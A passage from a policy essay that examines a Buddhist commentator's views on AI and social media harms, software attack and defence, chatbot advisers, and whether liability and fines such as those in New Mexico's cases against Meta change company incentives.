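He would also be wrong if sense-making turned out to be easy to repair. In the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, one week with fewer hostile posts made people slightly warmer towards the opposing party, so at least some of the damage may be reversible. AI could even help repair it. On CHT's June 2026 podcast, Raskin says chatbots can get 25% of people to stop believing a conspiracy theory. This alarms Raskin, since chatbots that persuasive could presumably spread false beliefs too. But if such tools did make people better at judging what is true, society wouldn't have to secure its sense-making before using AI.

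### Attack and defence in software

Fernando uses software as a more concrete example of something that is quicker to break than to repair. Suppose attackers and defenders both have an AI that finds the same bug. In the Awakin Calls highlights, he says the attackers only have to use the bug, while the defenders have to fix it, "and that takes much longer".

Suppose attackers and defenders find a bug at the same time. If an attack takes two days to prepare and a fix takes 60 days to write, test and install, users are exposed for 58 days. They would never be exposed if the defenders found the bug 58 days before the attackers. This is the idea behind Fernando's phrase "defense before offense". On the June podcast he praised Anthropic for holding back Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and for Project Glasswing, which used it for defence first.

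Fixing flaws has been slow even with a head start. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed. Some of the reports may be recent, but Fernando's argument would lead you to expect this backlog.

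But an unfixed flaw only does damage if somebody exploits it. Clubic (November 2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, with the share that attackers exploit still near 1.4%. That is about 1,400 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 at the same share of the 2025 total, so attackers are exploiting about twice as many as before. The share hasn't risen, though, as it probably should have if AI had made it much easier to turn a known flaw into an attack. Fernando is right that fixing is the bottleneck. Whether attackers have gained more than defenders depends on how much damage the attacks did and how many attacks the fixes prevented, and the counts of recorded and exploited flaws don't measure either.

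### Chatbots as advisers

Fernando is more hopeful about chatbots that give personal advice, because he compares them with what people have now. He told Lion's Roar that hundreds of millions of people have mental health problems and no therapist. Many couldn't afford one, and even more couldn't see one as often as they need to. He and friends who teach mindfulness had also tested chatbots on questions about Buddhist practice, and he thought GPT-4 did "a pretty good job". The programme for a class he taught that September, Spirit Rock's *Navigating Artificial Intelligence from a Buddhist Perspective* (2023), was more positive, calling AI's advice on Buddhist teaching "impressive".

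He suggested a tiered service in which a chatbot, tested and approved by human experts, answers basic questions and refers people to a human for harder ones. He warned that chatbots make things up and sound confident about it, which is most dangerous when the user knows little about the subject. He also said their advice improves as they learn more about the user, so getting good advice means giving up some privacy. He distrusts any tool that a person can't meditate without.

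By August 2026 he thought newer models gave "quite good comments" when people described their own meditation. But he warned that a chatbot won't calm a depressed or angry user as a person would, and said people should choose an experienced human if they can. A good teacher also sets an example of how to behave. He advises people who do use a chatbot to keep chats short and on topic, and to check in with a teacher from time to time.

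This advice relies on the user's self-control, which Fernando considers a weak defence against social media. Someone who is angry or depressed is probably the least likely to end the chat and call a teacher. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers more highly, so users may not notice when the chatbot's advice is bad. The tiered service relies less on users, because the provider decides when to bring in a human. But a provider that earns money when people return to its chatbot has a reason to refer as few of them as possible.

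## What remedies does he propose, and would they change the incentives?

Fernando judges a remedy by whether it costs the company money. He told Lion's Roar that any new law or movement "has to connect back to price", meaning that a company has to bear the financial cost of doing the wrong thing. That usually requires liability, a legal duty to pay for the harm it has caused.

### How public pressure becomes a cost

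In his conversation with Hübl, Fernando used *The Social Dilemma* to explain how this can happen. The film hardly affected prices by itself, because few people leave the platforms. But it raised awareness of the problem, which allowed legislators to create penalties and gave lawyers a reason to sue. On the Mind & Life Podcast, he said politicians could now "look good" fighting social media, and a worried parent at a school meeting no longer seemed paranoid. Whistleblowers add to the cost because leaked documents can show that a company knew about the harm.

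The court cases against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, partly fit this account. Insiders and campaigners testified, and the company now faces large payments. But New Mexico, which has won the biggest sums, sued under a consumer protection law from 1970 instead of waiting for a new law.

The process is also slow. In the Center for Humane Technology's 2026 podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, Harris says that in 2013 he and Raskin were already discussing the need for a tobacco-style trial of social media, which took another 13 years to happen.

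Fernando has two ideas for regulating AI, which changes quickly. He wants a way to penalise a company that "ran ahead irresponsibly", even if nobody yet knows what the harms will be. He also wants lawmakers to be able to revise rules more quickly, to narrow the governance gap. He doesn't explain how either would work. In existing law, the first idea is closest to negligence, where a court asks whether a company took reasonable care. But a negligence claim requires that somebody has been harmed. To punish a reckless release that hurt nobody, a regulator would need the power to issue fines.

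### How large must a penalty be?

In the example with two labs, a lab gains 1 by releasing a model early, whatever its rival does. A penalty changes the decision only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is more than 1. Any penalty above 1 is therefore enough if the lab is certain to pay, but it has to exceed 4 if only one case in four succeeds.

This is a problem for the simplest version of Fernando's rule, in which a company pays for the harm it did. Each early release does 3 units of harm. If one case in four succeeds, a lab that has to pay 3 when it loses expects to pay 0.75, so it still gains 0.25 by shipping. Paying for the harm removes that gain only if more than a third of cases succeed. Otherwise, courts have to make labs pay more than the harm they did, or lawmakers have to make the cases easier to win.

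AI companies are trying to make lawsuits against them harder to win. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Tsalidis, 2026) reports that developers argue state product liability laws don't apply to them. When the family of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued Character.AI, the chatbot company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech.

### Are real penalties large enough?

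Fernando thinks big technology companies treat penalties as a business expense. In the Awakin Calls highlights, he says their general model is that "paying a few billion dollars in fines is fine".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets fines far below that amount. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, it would be 0.002%.

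To avoid such a small fine, a company may still publish a document that costs little to write, but it is much less likely to report an incident that could lose it customers.

New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta led to a much larger penalty. The case began with a jury trial from 2 February to 24 March 2026, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey* that Raskin, who invented infinite scroll, told the jury he couldn't stop using it himself. The state asked for more than $2 billion. According to Fortune (2026), this was the maximum of $5,000 for each of two violations, multiplied by an estimated 208,700 users under 18.

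The jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden how much it knew about adults sexually exploiting children on its services. It set the penalty at $375 million, and in August a judge added $567 million, mainly for treatment and prevention, bringing the total to $942 million. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) put Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so the company earned $942 million in less than six days. That is roughly 0.5% of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. Meta's share price fell by about half a percent and recovered most of the loss the same day.

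Those comparisons support Fernando, but they don't account for New Mexico's small population of about 2.1 million, or 0.6% of the US total. If every state won the same amount per resident, Meta would owe about $150 billion, or two and a half years of profit. Dozens of other states have sued, so the eventual cost depends on how many of them win.

The judge also ordered Meta to make its platforms less addictive, limit how its chatbots interact with children and cap the hours that people under 17 can spend on its platforms. These orders could matter more than the money, because a company can't pay a fee and carry on as before. They also don't depend on users opting in. Arturo Béjar, a whistleblower who testified in a later trial, said that Meta's optional safety settings fail because most people never turn them on. In NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against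 Meta* (2026), he compares them to having to switch on the airbag "every time you get into the car". Meta said it would appeal the child-safety ruling.

Two months after Fernando's remark about fines, New Mexico won a separate case over Facebook's misleading statements about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. The judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about five months of profit. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the jury had counted nearly 44 million violations, for a total of $219.5 billion at $5,000 each, and that the judge cut this to about $570 per violation.

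Even Meta could hardly treat $25 billion as a routine expense, but it may never pay that much. To reach its count, the jury multiplied 26 misleading statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them. The law professor Peter Ormerod considers this the weakest part of the judgment because the state didn't prove that any particular person saw a statement or relied on it (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion, which is about three weeks of its profit and close to the kind of fine Fernando had in mind.

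A company deciding what to do today would struggle to predict its penalty. Over the summer, Meta settled cases with 46 states and two territories for $459 million in total, less than 2% of what one state then won in court. Penalties can also come late, since Meta's misleading statements went back more than 11 years. But New Mexico charges 15% interest a year until Meta pays, so the company gains little by prolonging the appeal.

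We can't tell from these figures whether the penalties deter. In the two-lab example, a lab compares the penalty with the 1 it gains by shipping early and ignores the rest of its earnings. A fine worth six days of profit could be enough to deter a company if the harmful feature earned less than that. Outsiders rarely know what a feature earned, which is one reason leaked documents are valuable.

### Measuring harm inside the company

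Fernando also wants to show companies how to design better products. CHT's course for technologists teaches six principles: respect human nature, minimise harmful consequences, be deliberate about values, build shared understanding, support fairness and justice, and help people thrive. He told the Mind & Life Podcast that the course tries to define these strictly enough that a company doing harm can't easily meet them. He had seen "mindfulness" lose much of its meaning when businesses adopted it, and he feared the same would happen to "humane technology".

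His most practical suggestion is the "anti-KPI". Technology companies track key performance indicators (KPIs), numbers that should rise when things are going well. An anti-KPI rises when things are going badly. For example, a platform might measure how long children stay in each session. Longer sessions look like success and often bring in more revenue. But if the platform also tracks reports of addiction and those are rising too, the company knows it has a problem.

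He also imagined a social network designed mainly to reduce the perception gap, so that political opponents would understand each other better. That would give a company a way to measure shared understanding.

But a company can know about a harm and still profit from it. The lab that measures its 3 units of public harm still gains 1 unit by shipping, unless the measurement affects someone's bonus or the company's legal costs. Fernando admits that more extractive products tend to beat humane ones.

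Liability can make companies less willing to look for harm. In the $25 billion case, the judge pointed out that Facebook kept making promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to collect such warnings. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring companies to measure certain harms and publish the results, but Fernando presents anti-KPIs as good design practice and doesn't propose making them compulsory.

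### What he asks individuals to do

Fernando advises people to stay away from products designed to capture attention. "Win it by not being in the fight," he said in his conversation with Hübl. He told Lion's Roar that people should keep their devices further away, cut down on notifications and use tools that limit their screen time, just as they would for a child. He calls this renunciation, a Buddhist term for giving something up. If he is right that willpower is a weak defence, deciding once, in advance, makes more sense than resisting every video. By his own test, though, renunciation does little to change the industry, because too few people leave to affect the price.

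For people who want to change the industry, his strategy is to "bring the consequences of the future close" by showing the public where current decisions are leading, so that pressure builds before the harm occurs. In the Awakin Calls highlights, he suggests researching harms that companies don't pay for and publishing the findings, which can support lawsuits. People who build technology can show that customers want a better product, and insiders can become whistleblowers with support from non-profits. He also recommends contacting politicians, but tells people to consider whether they know anyone who can reach the decision-makers.

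This could speed up a process that took 13 years for social media. It also relies on forecasts, and people may stop listening if the warnings don't come true on time. Fernando calls jobs the easiest consequence to show, yet his own forecast about jobs was far too early.

### Who should control powerful AI?

Fernando's general principle is "matching power with responsibility", which he applies to a dispute over whether a few companies should control the most powerful AI or everyone should have access to it. If a few companies control it, outsiders can't see what they are doing or easily hold them to account, and the companies may gain influence over their regulators. Giving everyone access includes giving it to criminals, and he thinks attackers benefit more than defenders. He sees "obvious trade-offs with both" and doesn't choose between them.

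His preference for liability makes the choice harder to avoid. A court can collect damages from a rich, easily found company, but it can do little about thousands of people running a model on their own computers. Fernando recognised this in 2023, when he told Hübl's audience that AI would be harder to regulate once people could run it on their phones. Liability therefore works best when a few companies hold most of the power, which is also when they are hardest to hold accountable in other ways.

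The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* (2026) adds that power is becoming more concentrated even as companies release models openly. If so, criminals could get capable models while a few companies keep most of the money, computers and political influence.

### How CHT's roadmap goes further

Camille Carlton, policy director at the Center for Humane Technology, and Pete Furlong, its senior policy analyst, produced the roadmap with colleagues. Its seven principles cover safety and transparency, a duty of care towards the public, human well-being, work, rights, international limits and the balance of power. On the center's podcast, Furlong picks clear accountability as the most important change, which is close to Fernando's price rule. Harris (2024) had argued for the same thing in the *Economist* article *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, calling for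 liability that exposes companies to "meaningful financial losses".

Carlton and Furlong are more specific than Fernando about the law. They want legislators to define AI as a product, so that developers have the same duties as carmakers. They point to the AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would do this. They also want independent safety tests before release, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

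Testing before release addresses a weakness in the price rule. Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, which is too late for irreparable damage. Carlton compares the current approach to "whack-a-mole", where a company releases a product, waits for it to cause harm and then tries to fix it. Required testing also gives a regulator something definite to enforce when the harms are still unknown. However, it can only catch problems that the testers think to look for.

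### Should the law regulate how people use AI?

Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks the law should punish harmful uses of AI, not regulate its development. In ITIF's *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault*, a podcast from a technology think tank, he compares rules on development to a tax that discourages good products along with bad ones. Large companies can afford the required assessments and audits, but a start-up may not even have a lawyer. He also says laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection already apply to people who use AI to break them.

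Perault's firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but his point about compliance costs is reasonable. The RAISE Act partly addresses this by covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Liability also interferes with development less than he fears, because developers can choose any method and pay only if the product does harm.

The disagreement is about who should be held responsible for harm. Perault's approach makes sense when a criminal clones someone's voice to steal money, provided the police can find the criminal. It works less well when the product does harm during ordinary use. In the suicide case against Character.AI, there was no criminal user to punish, and the family blamed the chatbot's design.

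### Can a court put a price on the harm?

Fernando himself raises the problem of pricing harms to children or democracy. "How do you put a price on those things, is what's so hard," he told the Mind & Life Podcast. The New Mexico child-safety case shows how far estimates can differ. An economist for the state put the cost of repairing the harm at $3.7 billion over 15 years, according to KANW (2026), and the judge ordered about 15% of that.

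A penalty can deter without matching the harm exactly. In the two-lab example, it has to exceed the lab's gain of 1, after allowing for the chance that the lab escapes payment, and the court doesn't need to know that the public lost 3. A company's own records may show roughly what a feature earned. But if judges set penalties too high, companies may also withdraw products that do more good than harm.

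Meta's lawyer similarly objected that if social media is a public nuisance, "then so is alcohol because of drunk ...", along with mobile phones and supermarkets that sell junk food, according to Claims Journal's *New Mexico Seeks $3.7B, Changes to Meta Platforms in Youth Harm Trial* (2026). He has a fair point that the idea could be applied too widely. But alcohol is an awkward example for Meta, since governments tax it and forbid its sale to children.

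Liability is weakest for the harm that worries Fernando most, which is damage to a whole society's ability to work out what is true. A family can sue over a child's death, but nobody can easily show how much of this wider damage one company caused, or who should receive the money. His price rule would need something like a tax or a direct limit on the product to address it.

### What about open models and other countries?

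A developer that lets anyone download its model can't take it back, and users can remove its safeguards. A court could still hold the developer responsible for releasing it, but only if the developer is within its jurisdiction and able to pay. A small company that causes a billion dollars of harm can lose only what it owns, so the rest of the harm doesn't affect its decision to release the model. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, examines how the prospect of insolvency changes a developer's incentive to take care. Compulsory insurance would help, since insurers would charge reckless developers more, but it wouldn't affect developers in countries that ignored the rule.

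Competition between countries creates a similar gap. Suppose only Lab A's country penalises early releases. Lab A waits and earns 1, while Lab B ships and earns 4. Without the penalty, both would have shipped and earned 2 each. Harm to the public falls from 6 to 3, so the rule does some good even without an international agreement. But Lab A has fallen behind a foreign rival, and its government may decide that the rule isn't worth it.

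On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Carlton replies that most state bills deal with products like chatbots, and she asks how a chatbot helps the United States compete with China. Her answer is good for consumer products, especially since a country can apply its rules to any foreign company that sells there. It is less convincing for the most advanced models, which governments want for their armies and economies. The roadmap calls for international limits on those models, on the grounds that no country benefits from AI that escapes human control. Such an agreement would also remove Lab A's disadvantage, but each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.
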